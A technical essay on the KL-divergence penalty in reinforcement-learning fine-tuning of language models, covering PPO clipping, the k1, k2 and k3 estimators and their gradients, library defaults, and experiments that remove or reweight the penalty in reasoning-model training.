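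The paper also proves that the best policy under a full KL penalty cannot be correct every time, whereas the best policy under the conditioned penalty can. However, the loss of accuracy is negligible at the small coefficients common in practice, as in the earlier example with binary rewards. The theorem assumes that the reward and the penalty apply to the same prompts, which they did not in the chat experiment.

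The conditioned penalty can be zero even when accuracy falls sharply, which is strange if its purpose is to prevent forgetting. Suppose the probabilities of a problem's two correct answers fall from 0.3 and 0.1 to 0.03 and 0.01. The model has lost nine tenths of its accuracy, but the penalty is zero because the odds between the correct answers are unchanged. The training procedure partly makes up for this by making the saved correct answers more probable when none of the policy's eight attempts at an old problem is correct. Adding a term that directly opposed any fall in accuracy on the old problems did not consistently help.

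Replay alone preserved mathematical ability about as well as the conditioned penalty did. Most of the protection therefore seems to come from continued training on old problems, much as InstructGPT's came from continued training on pretraining text.

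## What the training code actually penalises

The target distribution π* describes a trained model only if training follows the penalised objective, and training code can depart from that objective. The code usually also limits the policy's movement in a way that isn't part of the objective. The line that is supposed to penalise KL divergence can have the gradient of some other quantity, or no useful gradient.

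### Two kinds of closeness

PPO's clipping keeps the policy near π_old, the version of itself that wrote the current batch of responses, whereas the KL penalty keeps it near the fixed π_ref. Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer*, a documentation page for the TRL training library, confuses the two. It describes clipping as a limit on deviation from "the reference policy", although the formula just above compares the policy with π_old.

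For each token, PPO computes the ratio ρ of its probability under the current policy to its probability under π_old. It also estimates an advantage A, which is positive if the response did better than expected. Training then maximises

min(ρ · A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A)

where clip moves any ratio outside the range to its nearest end. With ε = 0.2, a common setting, a token with a positive advantage stops contributing to the gradient once ρ exceeds 1.2. A token with a negative advantage stops once ρ falls below 0.8. So a token that had a probability of 0.10 has no incentive of its own to rise above 0.12. It can still go higher, because updates for other tokens change the same weights, and clipping does nothing to pull it back.

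The next batch comes from the updated policy, so the limit resets. A token whose probability rose by 20 per cent in every batch would go from 1 in 10,000 to 91 per cent in 50 batches. Clipping therefore slows drift from the starting point without capping it. Gao and colleagues found that this indirect slowing reduced overoptimisation more than an explicit penalty did.

Jacob Hilton's suggestion that a well-tuned PPO could do without the KL term was about the practice of the time, when trainers optimised policies only a little. In a short run, controlling how fast the policy changes is nearly the same as controlling how far it moves in total. This no longer holds over thousands of batches, because small changes can add up to a large one.

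Clipping also measures a step by the ratio of a token's new probability to its old one, which can be a poor guide to how much probability has moved. If a token's probability goes from 0.001 to 0.002, the ratio is 2, far outside the limit, though very little probability has moved. A change from 0.50 to 0.59 moves 90 times as much and stays within the limit. Lambert's *Regularization in RL, Why RL Generalizes, and Why SFT Forgets* describes a 2026 alternative, DPPO, which estimates how much probability has moved between the two policies and ignores tokens for which the estimate is too large.

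He and colleagues argue that the two limits increasingly conflict. As the current policy moves away from the initial one, fewer policies are close to both, and good ones can fall outside the overlap. Their remedy puts both limits into one penalty,

β · [α · KL(π || π_ref) + (1 − α) · KL(π || π_old)]

where α is between 0 and 1. Apart from a constant, this equals β times the KL divergence from a single blended reference, proportional to π_ref^α · π_old^(1−α). On prompts asking for help, ordinary PPO beat the initial model in 80.9 per cent of comparisons judged by another language model. The combined penalty raised this to 88.4 per cent without clipping and 90.4 per cent with it.

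The blended reference moves during training, but it doesn't lead to a new kind of target. Suppose the reward is fixed and each round of training reaches its optimum. Then

π_new ∝ π_ref^α · π_old^(1−α) · exp(r/β)

and repeating the step converges to π_ref · exp(r/(αβ)), up to normalisation. That is the ordinary target for a penalty coefficient of αβ. With β = 0.1 and α = 0.5, for example, the policy ends where an ordinary penalty of 0.05 would have taken it. He and colleagues also report more reward at the same KL divergence, which under these assumptions must come from an easier route to the same family of targets.

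### Estimating the divergence from samples

Computing KL(π || π_ref) exactly would mean summing over every possible response. Training code samples responses instead and averages some function of their probabilities. Schulman (2020), in *Approximating KL Divergence*, a blog post that much of this code relies on, compares three such functions. Writing q for π_ref(y)/π(y), they are

k1 = −log q

k2 = ½ · (log q)²

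k3 = q − 1 − log q

k1 is the log ratio whose average is, by definition, the KL divergence, so its mean is exactly right. But its individual values are noisy and often negative, while a KL divergence can't be negative. k2 is never negative and is less noisy, but its mean is slightly wrong. k3 adds q − 1 to k1, where q = π_ref/π. The mean of q over the policy's samples is Σ π · (π_ref/π) = 1, so the added term leaves the mean of k1 unchanged while cancelling much of the noise.

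The mixed policy from the three-reply example gives the replies probabilities of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, while the reference model gives them 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05.

| Estimator | First reply | Second reply | Third reply | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| k1 | −0.56 | 0.47 | 1.39 | 0.241 |
| k2 | 0.16 | 0.11 | 0.96 | 0.299 |
| k3 | 0.19 | 0.10 | 0.64 | 0.241 |

Schulman tested the estimators on pairs of normal distributions. When the distributions nearly coincided, with a true divergence of 0.005, the standard deviation of k1 was 20 times the true value, compared with 1.42 times for k2 and k3. At a true divergence of 0.5, the three were about equally noisy, and k2 was 25 per cent too high on average. Schulman concluded that k3 looked strictly better than k2.

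Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF*, dispute that this holds in general, because k3 can have infinite variance when the two distributions have very different tails. A milder version of the problem occurs if the reference model gives a response 10 per cent of the time and the policy gives it once in a million samples. For that response q is 100,000, so it contributes 0.1 to the average of q. Almost every batch will miss the response, and k3 will then be about 0.1 nats too low.

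*Better Estimation of the Kullback–Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* (Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, 2025) describes a better way to reduce the noise, by averaging over the possible next tokens at each position instead of using only the token the policy sampled.

### The gradient each choice produces

Schulman's post is about measuring KL divergence, often to monitor a run. Training requires a gradient, which depends on whether the programmer puts the KL estimate in the reward or in the loss. In the reward, the estimate is a fixed number. The program subtracts β times that number from the response's score, and the RL algorithm makes the response less probable in proportion. If the estimate is in the loss, the program differentiates it with respect to the weights.

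Ziegler and colleagues put k1 in the reward, and InstructGPT later did the same. GRPO, which DeepSeek developed and later used to train R1, puts k3 in the loss. According to Liu and colleagues, the GRPO paper justified this by citing Schulman's argument that k3 is unbiased.

That argument doesn't carry over to gradients. Changing the weights changes the average of an estimate in two ways: it alters the estimate for each response, and it alters which responses the policy samples. Differentiating the estimate captures only the first. For the true divergence, both together give

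∇KL(π || π_ref) = Σ ∇π · log(π/π_ref) + Σ π · ∇log π

The last sum, Σ ∇π, equals 0 and is the term that ordinary RL algorithms can ignore. Since ∇π = π · ∇log π, the rest equals E[log(π/π_ref) · ∇log π]. This is the gradient from putting k1 in the reward.

*On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (Tang and Munos, 2025) derives the gradient when k1, k2 or k3 goes in the loss instead. In each case the gradient is an average of ∇log π(y) times a multiplier, and only the multiplier differs. The table assumes that the samples come from the current policy.

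| Estimator and place | Multiplier | Gradient on average |
| --- | --- | --- |
| k1 in the reward | log(π/π_ref) | Reverse KL |
| k1 in the loss | 1 | Zero |
| k2 in the loss | log(π/π_ref) | Reverse KL |
| k3 in the loss | 1 − π_ref/π | Forward KL |
| k3 in the reward | π_ref/π − 1 + log(π/π_ref) | Reverse KL minus forward KL |

With k1 in the loss, the reference model drops out of the gradient because log π_ref doesn't depend on the policy's weights. The remaining term is equivalent to subtracting β from every reward. This doesn't change the gradient on average, but it adds noise to each batch.

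The gradient of k2 = ½ · (log q)² is log(π/π_ref) · ∇log π. Averaged over samples from π, this equals the gradient of the KL, even though k2 is a biased estimate of the KL itself.

Differentiating k3 gives (1 − q) · ∇log π, where q = π_ref/π. The ∇log π term averages to zero over samples from π. The other term averages to −Σ π · (π_ref/π) · ∇log π = −Σ π_ref · ∇log π, which is the gradient of KL(π_ref || π). This gradient comes entirely from the q − 1 that Schulman added to reduce noise. Tang and Munos show this by multiplying q − 1 by an arbitrary number λ. The KL estimate is unbiased for any λ, but the strength of the penalty is proportional to λ, so at λ = 0 there is no penalty.

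The forward KL gradient still pulls the policy towards the reference model, but with different strength. If a response is 1,000 times as likely under the policy as under the reference model, the reverse KL multiplier is 6.9 and the k3 multiplier is just under 1. If the response is 1,000 times less likely, the multipliers are −6.9 and −999. With k3 in the loss, the pull is therefore weak against responses the policy produces too often and very strong towards those it produces too rarely, on the few occasions when it samples them.

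Putting k3 in the reward is worse. Suppose the probability of the first reply in the example has fallen from 70 per cent to 1 per cent. Then k1 is −4.2, and subtracting it gives the reply a bonus that helps raise its probability again. But k3 is 64.8, so subtracting it penalises the reply heavily for having become rare, and training makes it even rarer.

With k3 in the loss, the best policy is the one that a forward KL penalty would give, not the Bayesian posterior π* that Korbak and colleagues derived. Tang and Munos confirmed this in a small simulation. The derivation of π* still applies to InstructGPT's objective, but not to the objective that GRPO follows in its published form.

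Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning*, view k3 more favourably, as an exact form of "unnormalised" KL, a version of the divergence for distributions that need not add up to 1. A language model's probabilities do add up to 1, so unnormalised KL has the same value as ordinary KL. Tang and Munos call differentiating k3 a bug rather than a design choice. The two positions are compatible, because Zhang and colleagues derive losses whose gradients match the divergence they intend, and simply differentiating k3 doesn't produce those gradients.

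### Tokens, groups and old samples

Code usually computes the penalty token by token, but an early token can affect the divergence at later ones, for instance by starting a sentence that the reference model would continue differently. The correct gradient therefore multiplies each token's ∇log π by the sum of its own log ratio and all later ones. A penalty in the loss includes only the token's own log ratio. Liu and colleagues prove that k2 in the loss is equivalent to k1 in the reward, but they treat the whole response as a single action. The equivalence fails if the code squares each token's log ratio separately. Applied token by token, k3 in the loss also doesn't exactly minimise the forward KL between whole responses, because it compares next-token probabilities after openings generated by the policy, while the forward KL would use openings generated by the reference model.

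Placement also changes the strength of the penalty in GRPO, which divides each response's reward by the standard deviation within its group. If 8 of 16 responses are correct, with rewards of 1 and 0, the standard deviation is 0.5. If only one is correct, it is about 0.24, so the division magnifies the reward roughly twice as much. A penalty in the reward is magnified too, but a penalty in the loss is not, so the same β in the loss is about half as strong, relative to the original reward, on the harder problem. When all 16 responses are correct or all are wrong, the reward has no effect and only the penalty moves the policy.

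Another error appears when the samples are out of date. Trainers often make several updates on one batch, so after the first update the policy is no longer the one that wrote the responses. PPO corrects for this by multiplying by the ratio ρ, which also corrects a penalty placed inside the reward. Zhang and colleagues note that GRPO's separate KL term lacks this factor. PyTorch's *torchrl.objectives.llm.k3 kl token estimate*, a documentation page for another library, warns that k3 doesn't estimate KL in either direction on tokens that the current policy didn't generate.

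Multiplying k3 by ρ and differentiating the product repairs more than the stale samples. The gradient is

∇(ρ · k3) = ρ · (k3 · ∇log π + ∇k3)

The two terms in brackets are k3 in the reward and k3 in the loss. Their forward KL parts cancel and leave the reverse KL for each token. This works even on the first update, when ρ is 1 everywhere, because ρ still has a gradient.

*Future-KL Regularized GRPO* proposes another fix, a combined estimator with the value of k3 and the gradient of k2. With old samples, that gradient is also biased, though generally less than the gradients of k1 and k3.

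### How much the choice matters in practice

This may matter little when the two distributions are close, because the forward and reverse KL are then nearly equal. For the mixed policy, they are 0.20 and 0.24 nats. Tang and Munos trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on mathematics with β = 0.001, using either k3 in the loss or a correct gradient, and the two runs earned about the same reward at each KL divergence. The results differed when they trained a model of the same size to imitate a 70-billion-parameter one purely by minimising the reverse KL. The correct gradient steadily reduced the divergence, and did so faster when it accounted for later tokens, while k3 in the loss made little progress.

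Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, ran the broadest comparison. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 7,500 mathematics problems with a reward for correct answers. They put k1 or k3 in either the reward or the loss, and set β to 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 or 1. They sampled each batch from the current policy, so old samples did not affect the results.

| Configuration | Result |
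| --- | --- |
| k1 in the reward | Stable, with the best test scores of the four |
| k3 in the loss | Stable, with lower test scores |
| k1 in the loss | Unstable for Llama at every β except 0.1, and for Qwen at some values |
| k3 in the reward | Partial or complete collapse at every β |

The failures are consistent with the gradients. In theory, k1 in the loss should have the same effect as no penalty, and in the stable runs it did. Shah and colleagues suggest that the added noise caused the other runs to fail. They attribute the collapse with k3 in the reward to bias and noise, but the direction of the bias seems enough to explain it, since it pushes the probability of rare responses towards zero.

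At β = 0.05, Qwen's scores with k1 in the reward were on average 6 per cent higher on two mathematics tests, and 19 per cent higher on college physics, chemistry and biology, than with the other stable configuration. Llama's gain was larger in mathematics, at 16 per cent, than in the sciences, at 4 per cent. These are relative gains, so 19 per cent would take a score of 50 to 59.5.

It is less clear that the correct gradient caused the higher scores. Raising β lowered the scores in both configurations, and the same β doesn't constrain the policy equally in both. The policies trained with k3 in the loss stayed closer to the original model in forward KL, so they may have scored lower because their penalty was effectively stronger. Choosing the best β separately for each configuration would be a fairer test. Shah and colleagues found that k3 in both the reward and the loss, which restores the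 reverse KL gradient, beat k3 in the loss alone. That rules out k3 itself as the cause, but not a difference in penalty strength. They also say that their measurements of divergence and entropy don't explain the gap.

A second set of experiments deliberately used samples from a policy several updates out of date, as happens in asynchronous training, where some machines write responses while others update the model. Qwen3-4B-Instruct learned an arithmetic puzzle with delays of 5, 10 and 20 updates and a β of 0.005. Training was unstable without a penalty and stable with either k1 in the reward or k3 in the loss. Qwen2.5-7B gave the same result on mathematics with a delay of 10. All of these gradients are biased when the samples are old, so stability can't depend on an exact gradient. The penalty towards the reference model can therefore stabilise training when clipping, the usual method, is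 not enough.

Zhang and colleagues report that a method with corrected weights scored up to 6 percentage points higher than DAPO, a GRPO variant without a KL penalty, on two years of the AIME mathematics competition. With longer responses, it reached 52 per cent on the 2025 problems, compared with 47 per cent for the official Qwen3-4B-Instruct. But the method also uses its own form of clipping and periodically updates the reference model, so these scores don't isolate the effect of the KL correction.

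### Which code was affected

Tang and Munos reported that the KL loss has the wrong gradient in the pseudocode for GRPO and in two open-source libraries, TRL and Open Instruct. Many later papers borrowed the same loss. An exception is ProRL, a recipe for long training runs, which uses k2 in the loss, according to Liu and colleagues.

By mid-2026 several libraries had made the issue moot by turning the penalty off, though not all had.

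| Library | KL penalty |
| --- | --- |
| TRL (GRPO) | Off by default; k3 in the loss if the user sets β above zero |
| Unsloth (GRPO) | Off by default, and no reference model is loaded |
| Open Instruct | In the loss, with a fixed β of 0.05 |
| VeRL and SkyRL | Settings available for k1 in the reward |
| OpenRLHF | k1 in the reward, provided the user leaves the KL loss off |
| Prime-RL | KL loss apparently removed |

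The entry for Open Instruct comes from Lambert, who also shows a healthy run from the same library with β = 0. Shah and colleagues list the settings for VeRL, SkyRL and OpenRLHF. The entry for Unsloth comes from its *Advanced Reinforcement Learning Documentation*, which lists lower memory use and faster training as the benefits of leaving out the reference model.

By default, GRPO in TRL has no KL penalty, and its clipping has no effect. The library makes one update per batch unless the user asks for more, and on the first update every ratio ρ is 1, so there is nothing to clip. The default loss therefore doesn't enforce closeness to either the reference model or the policy that generated the batch, and how far the policy drifts depends mainly on the learning rate, the length of the run and the reward.

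## Results from training without the penalty

Each reason for the KL penalty predicts a different kind of damage when trainers remove it. If the penalty guards against reward-model errors, true quality should fall while the reward-model score keeps rising. If it preserves variety, the policy's outputs should become less varied. If it protects old abilities, scores on unrelated tests should drop. Since 2025, many developers of reasoning models have set the penalty's coefficient β to 0, usually to save memory or improve results. Their runs can be compared with these predictions, but few isolate the penalty's effect, because the developers usually changed other things as well.

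### PPO on a learned reward model

In an early test, Sun, Gupta and Iyyer (2023, *Exploring the impact of low-rank adaptation on the performance, efficiency, and regularization*) trained LLaMA 7B to follow instructions, using PPO and a reward model trained on human preferences. They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices. These matrices had about 0.2 per cent as many parameters as the model. A panel of language models then compared the responses with those of OpenAI's text-davinci-003 on 805 instructions.

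| Training | Win rate, per cent |
| --- | --- |
| Supervised model, before PPO | 37.0 |
| PPO with the usual KL penalty (k1) | 46.7 |
| PPO with negative log ratios set to zero | 47.5 |
| PPO with no penalty | 48.2 |
| PPO with k3 as the penalty | 49.0 |
| PPO with a Jensen–Shannon penalty | 49.8 |

Removing the penalty did no harm. The result for k3 is odd, because Sun and colleagues put the estimate in the reward, and Shah and colleagues later found that this ruined training at every β they tried. But the lowest β Shah and colleagues tried was 0.05, while Sun and colleagues used 0.02 and trained for only 100 steps. If even a penalty with a badly wrong gradient did no damage, the runs were probably too short, or the trainable weights too few, for any penalty to matter much.

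Sun and colleagues suspected that LoRA acts as a regulariser, since it leaves most of the network unchanged, but they lacked the hardware to repeat the experiment with full fine-tuning. They also used a form of early stopping, reporting results at 100 steps because win rates levelled off around then. So training against a learned reward model does not always require a KL penalty, at least when something else keeps the policy from moving far from its starting point.

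### Why DAPO and Dr. GRPO dropped the term

*DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, describes the best-known recipe without the penalty. Qwen2.5-32B, trained with this recipe on competition mathematics, scored 50 per cent on the 2024 AIME problems. DeepSeek's run on the same base model reached 47 per cent with twice as many updates.

The paper explains the removal in a few sentences. RLHF is supposed to adjust a model's behaviour without moving it far from the initial model, whereas a model learning to write long chains of reasoning can diverge a great deal, so "this restriction is not necessary". The argument is incomplete because, although a large divergence suggests that a strong penalty would hinder learning, some of that divergence could still be harmful.

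The results also do not isolate the effect of removing the KL term. Ordinary GRPO scored 30 per cent, and the researchers reached 50 per cent by adding five changes one at a time. The largest gain, 8 points, came with dynamic sampling, which discards questions that the model always or never answers correctly. Removing the KL term is not one of the five changes, so the table provides no evidence that it contributed to the 20-point gain.

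Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) give a better reason for dropping the penalty in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, which introduced Dr. GRPO, a correction to how GRPO weights long responses and very easy or hard questions. They point out that RLHF trains its reward model on responses from the reference model, so the penalty keeps the policy where the reward model is accurate, whereas a rule that checks the final answer works equally well on any response. They conclude that the penalty can be dropped, which saves the memory and computation that the reference model requires and might improve performance. They used β = 0 throughout, so they did not measure the effect of dropping it either.

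### What a correct checker makes unnecessary

Dr. GRPO's argument covers only one function of the penalty, protection against errors in a learned reward, and it supports keeping the penalty when the reward is learned. The success of reasoning models is weak evidence about whether RLHF needs the penalty, because their trainers removed the penalty and the flawed reward model together.

Even a verifiable reward is only as accurate as its checker. DAPO rewrote its mathematics problems so that every answer was an integer, because rules for reading formulas make mistakes. It also found that the usual practice of punishing responses that hit the length limit was an error, since the reasoning in some of them was sound. Ignoring these responses raised the AIME score from 30 to 36 per cent. An error like this is simple to correct in the reward, so a KL penalty would have been a poor remedy.

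A checker does nothing to keep correct answers varied. In their first PPO and GRPO runs, the DAPO team saw randomness fall quickly, until some groups of responses were nearly identical. They responded by loosening PPO's clipping instead of using a KL penalty. With the usual upper limit of 20 per cent, a token with a probability of 0.01 can rise only to 0.012 before it stops contributing to the gradient, while a token at 0.9 can rise to 1. DAPO raises the upper limit to 28 per cent, so the rare token can reach 0.0128, and leaves the lower limit at 20 per cent. *Scaling Up RL* (2025), a study of prolonged training, adopted the same change and reports that it preserved randomness and reduced premature collapse, though its recipe also includes a KL penalty and periodic resets of the reference model.

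Dymetman warns that at β = 0 the objective no longer refers to the base model, which could lead to catastrophic forgetting of old abilities. Shenfeld and colleagues nevertheless found little forgetting in GRPO runs without the penalty, apparently because a model that learns from its own responses tends to stay close to its starting point. Testing for forgetting is still necessary when the penalty is weakened. *Euston* (2026), which trains an 8-billion-parameter model to judge whether mathematical statements are true, uses β = 0.001 and treats tests of general ability as essential because a penalty that weak lets the model drift far from the base model.

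The reference model can also be a poor guide in this kind of training. RLHF usually starts from a model that has learned from good demonstrations, while DAPO and Dr. GRPO start from a base model. Liu, Chen and colleagues ran Qwen2.5-Math-7B on five mathematics tests before any reinforcement learning. Its average score was 38.2 per cent with the bare question and 0.0 per cent with the prompt format DeepSeek had used for R1. A strong penalty during training with the R1 format would pull the policy towards a model that almost always fails. On the Bayesian account, this model is a bad prior, so it is reasonable to use a weaker prior or none.

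### Which laboratories still use it

DeepSeek has kept the penalty but loosened it. *ARMOR* reports that R1 used a coefficient (β) of 0.001 and periodically replaced the reference model with the current policy. If a correct answer earns a reward of 1, the policy would have to drift 1,000 nats from the reference model before the penalty cancelled that reward, ignoring GRPO's rescaling of rewards.

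*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the technical report on a later flagship model, says that different domains benefit from different strengths of penalty. For mathematics, a weak penalty or none can give better results. DeepSeek also multiplied k3 by the ratio of the current policy's probabilities to those of the policy that generated the batch. This correction restores the reverse KL gradient. DeepSeek made the repair nine months after DAPO had called the penalty unnecessary, and presented it as a way to stabilise large-scale training.

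*PrAg-PO* (Lu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that neither ByteDance's DAPO nor GSPO, from Alibaba's Qwen team, uses a KL penalty, and calls dropping it "a common practice". Late in 2026, *Measuring the Marginal Value of Verifier-Based RL Beyond Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) still used GRPO with a KL coefficient of zero.

These papers do not show whether OpenAI, Anthropic or Google use the penalty to train their leading models. The DAPO team complained in 2025 that OpenAI and DeepSeek had withheld key details of how they trained their reasoning models, and a developer may train its flagship product with a different algorithm from the one it published.

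The penalty remains the default in accounts of RLHF with learned rewards. *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a 2026 textbook, says that such training "typically includes" it. Recent experiments on learned reward models mostly try to improve it. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, for example, resetting the reference model worked better than lowering β. Commercial post-training may differ from what textbooks and research papers describe.

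The penalty is sometimes omitted even when another model supplies the reward. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) trained a 35-billion-parameter model to check mathematical proofs, using scores from an AI judge and no KL penalty. The judge gave 1.0 for an exact match, 0.75 or 0.5 for weaker matches and 0 for a wrong verdict. The names of these grades suggest that the judge compared each response with a known assessment, which is much easier than deciding which of two essays people would prefer. An AI judge used this way may be closer to an automatic checker than to an RLHF reward model.

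### Long runs that collapse

Training without the penalty often works for hundreds of updates and then fails. Lu and colleagues used DAPO and Dr. GRPO to train three small models on a fixed set of about 8,500 competition problems, and accuracy collapsed after roughly 400 to 1,500 steps. Their own method, PrAg-PO, also has no KL penalty, but models trained with it kept improving for more than 2,000 steps. PrAg-PO varies the instructions that accompany each problem and rewards the model for following the requested format.

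They also tried GRPO with β raised from 0.001 to 0.04. The larger penalty delayed the collapse, but accuracy was substantially lower throughout. In the main comparison, GRPO used the smaller penalty and the other two methods used none. The table gives the percentage of test questions each method answered correctly at its best checkpoint.

| Starting model | GRPO, β = 0.001 | DAPO | PrAg-PO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
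| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 48.4 | 49.6 | 51.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 56.5 | 57.6 | 62.3 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 54.1 | 60.7 | 62.0 |

DAPO's advantage over GRPO could come from dropping the penalty or from its looser clipping, since Lu and colleagues changed both. The table also uses each method's best checkpoint, which hides the collapse, so it would not show the benefit of a penalty that mainly delays collapse.

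The July 2026 experiments in *ARMOR* are a better test because they compare different penalties from the same starting point. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with DAPO and saved the model when its AIME 2024 score peaked. They then resumed training from that checkpoint, using it as the new reference model.

| β after resuming | Result |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | AIME score fell at once |
| 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1 | Brief improvement, then collapse |
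| 1.0 | Stable, but no further improvement |

None of these settings gave lasting improvement. Using the original base model as the reference was worse still, and performance quickly deteriorated.

The model's score on the training problems kept rising while its AIME score fell, even though an automatic checker marked both sets of answers. This resembles overoptimisation but has a different cause. The checker marked the training answers accurately, but the model had learned ways of answering those problems that did not work on new ones. Even an accurate reward is an imperfect measure of mathematical skill when it is based on a limited set of problems, and the Dr. GRPO argument does not account for this.

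The researchers blame the direction of the penalty, because reverse KL increases only slightly when the policy drops valid methods. Their measurements seem to support this, since raising β shrank the reverse KL much faster than the forward KL. But their main runs used k3 in the loss, whose gradient on average roughly matches that of the forward KL. They found the same pattern with k2, whose gradient follows the reverse KL. If both penalties failed in the same way, direction is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

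Sampling may explain more, since neither penalty can do much to revive a method that has almost disappeared from the policy's own responses.

To address this, ARMOR removes the penalty and adds one correct response from the reference model to every group, so that the policy keeps seeing methods it might otherwise drop. This alone stabilised training. To raise peak performance as well, ARMOR computes PPO's clipping ratio for a blend of the policy and the reference model, which allows larger changes where the reference model gives a token high probability. For example, if the blend is 80 per cent policy and the reference model gives a token a probability of 0.3, the policy can raise its own probability for that token from 0.01 to 0.027 instead of 0.012.

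With both changes, the average score on three mathematics tests rose from 40.6 to 45.8 for Qwen2.5-Math-7B and from 45.6 to 54.3 for Qwen3-8B. Scores on two tests of general knowledge and science rose too. Updating the reference model every 80 to 160 steps worked better than keeping it fixed. These runs had no KL penalty but still depended on a reference model, which now supplied training data.

*Target Policy Optimization* (2026) also reports that GRPO collapses without a KL term when the only reward comes at the end of a response. But the researchers trained small models from scratch, with no earlier model to preserve, and their term penalised divergence from the policy that had generated the current batch. It limited how far each update moved the policy, as PPO's clipping usually does, so removing it doesn't test the effect of staying close to a reference model.

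### Loosening the penalty in selected places

If a weak penalty fails to prevent collapse and a strong one prevents learning, it may help to apply different strengths in different places. DeepSeek varies β by domain, and other researchers vary it by token or by prompt.

In *Ignore the KL Penalty!*, Vassoyan, Beau and Plaud (2025) trained a small version of GPT-2, with 85 million parameters, to add numbers by writing out each step. They first trained it on numbers of up to seven digits, then used reinforcement learning on eight-digit sums, with a reward of 1 for a correct total. The model's mistakes were concentrated at a few points where it treated the number as shorter than it was. One wrong token there nearly always made the answer wrong, and the model was much less certain about these "critical tokens" than about the rest.

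Their penalty multiplies each token's log ratio by a weight,

weight = [(H_max − H) / H_max]^m

where H is the entropy of the reference model's prediction at that point, H_max is the largest possible entropy and m is a setting. If the reference model is certain, the weight is 1. Suppose instead that it is split evenly between two of 20 possible characters. Its entropy is then 0.69 out of a maximum of 3.00, so the weight is 0.77 when m is 1 and 0.07 when m is 10. The penalty still protects the steps that the model already knows, while leaving it freer to change its mind where it was unsure.

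The weighted penalty clearly outperformed the ordinary one. The probability of the right choice at a critical token rose and stayed high with the weighted penalty, whereas with the ordinary penalty it often rose and then fell back to its starting value. Despite the paper's title, the method only partly ignores the penalty, and the main comparison does not include a run with no penalty at all. Vassoyan and colleagues acknowledge that the weight does not help when the reference model is confidently wrong, because the penalty then stays at full strength.

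Matrenok, Menet and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training*, derive a different strength for each prompt. They replace the expected reward with pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts is correct, and keep the KL penalty. For right-or-wrong rewards, the best policy is the same as for ordinary training with the coefficient

β_eff = β / [k · (1 − p)^(k−1)]

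where p is that policy's own success rate on the prompt. Take k = 4. A problem with p = 0.1 has a coefficient of about a third of β, while one with p = 0.9 has a coefficient of 250β. When the model already solves a problem reliably, another attempt adds little to pass@k, so the policy has no reason to abandon its other approaches. Where it usually fails, the penalty mostly gets out of the way. A single global β cannot do both, which may be part of the reason why the experiments with one β for everything look so discouraging.

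### Whether the penalty confines training to old behaviour

Removing the penalty also tests the common description of reinforcement learning as redistributing probability within a language model's pretrained distribution. Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) write in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* that post-training can be understood this way "because of the KL-constraint". The formula for π* partly supports this, because a response with a reference probability of exactly zero stays at zero.

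But a language model gives nearly every string some probability, and the factor exp(r/β) can be very large. At β = 0.001, a reward of 1 multiplies a correct response's odds against a wrong one by e^1000, or about 10^434. Even a proof that the reference model would write once in 10^100 attempts could become the usual response. At the coefficients that reasoning recipes use, the penalty hardly restricts what the best policy can do.

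Clay and colleagues varied how likely the model was to produce a behaviour before training and how much partial credit the reward gave, but they did not compare runs with and without the penalty. In one experiment, they trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on a single AIME problem that it initially solved in 3.9 per cent of attempts.

| Reward | Success after training, per cent |
| --- | --- |
| Correct final answer only | 10.2 |
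| Partial credit for steps | 92.2 |

Partial credit took the model from 10 per cent to 92, which should not have happened if the KL penalty had been holding it back. The obstacle was sampling, because a model that rarely reaches the answer rarely earns a reward and so has little to learn from. Later in the paper, Clay and colleagues also attribute the limits of reinforcement learning to sparse rewards.

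A second task, in which models had to produce a particular film quotation, shows how much a model's initial success rate matters. Without partial credit for similar strings, training raised Qwen2-7B's success rate from 3.5 to 99.9 per cent, but Qwen3-1.7B's only from 0.5 to 10 per cent. At the smaller model's starting rate, a group of 16 samples includes the quotation about 7 per cent of the time. With partial credit, that model reached 49 per cent.

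Runs without a penalty are further evidence against the claim that the KL penalty causes RL to concentrate probability on what the model already does well. In Li and colleagues' experiments on database queries, GRPO did this even without a KL term tying it to the reference model.

When the reward only marks answers right or wrong, a varied policy can be optimal without a penalty, as long as it is always correct. Matrenok and colleagues therefore go too far in calling KL regularisation "a prerequisite for non-degenerate optimal policies", a stronger claim than Clay and colleagues make. Without the penalty, which always-correct policy training produces depends on the initial model and on which answers happen to appear during training, so the base model still shapes the result even though it is no longer part of the objective.

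The same dependence limits what partial credit can achieve. Qwen3-8B never produced the film quotation in 10,000 attempts before training, and did not learn to produce it with either reward.
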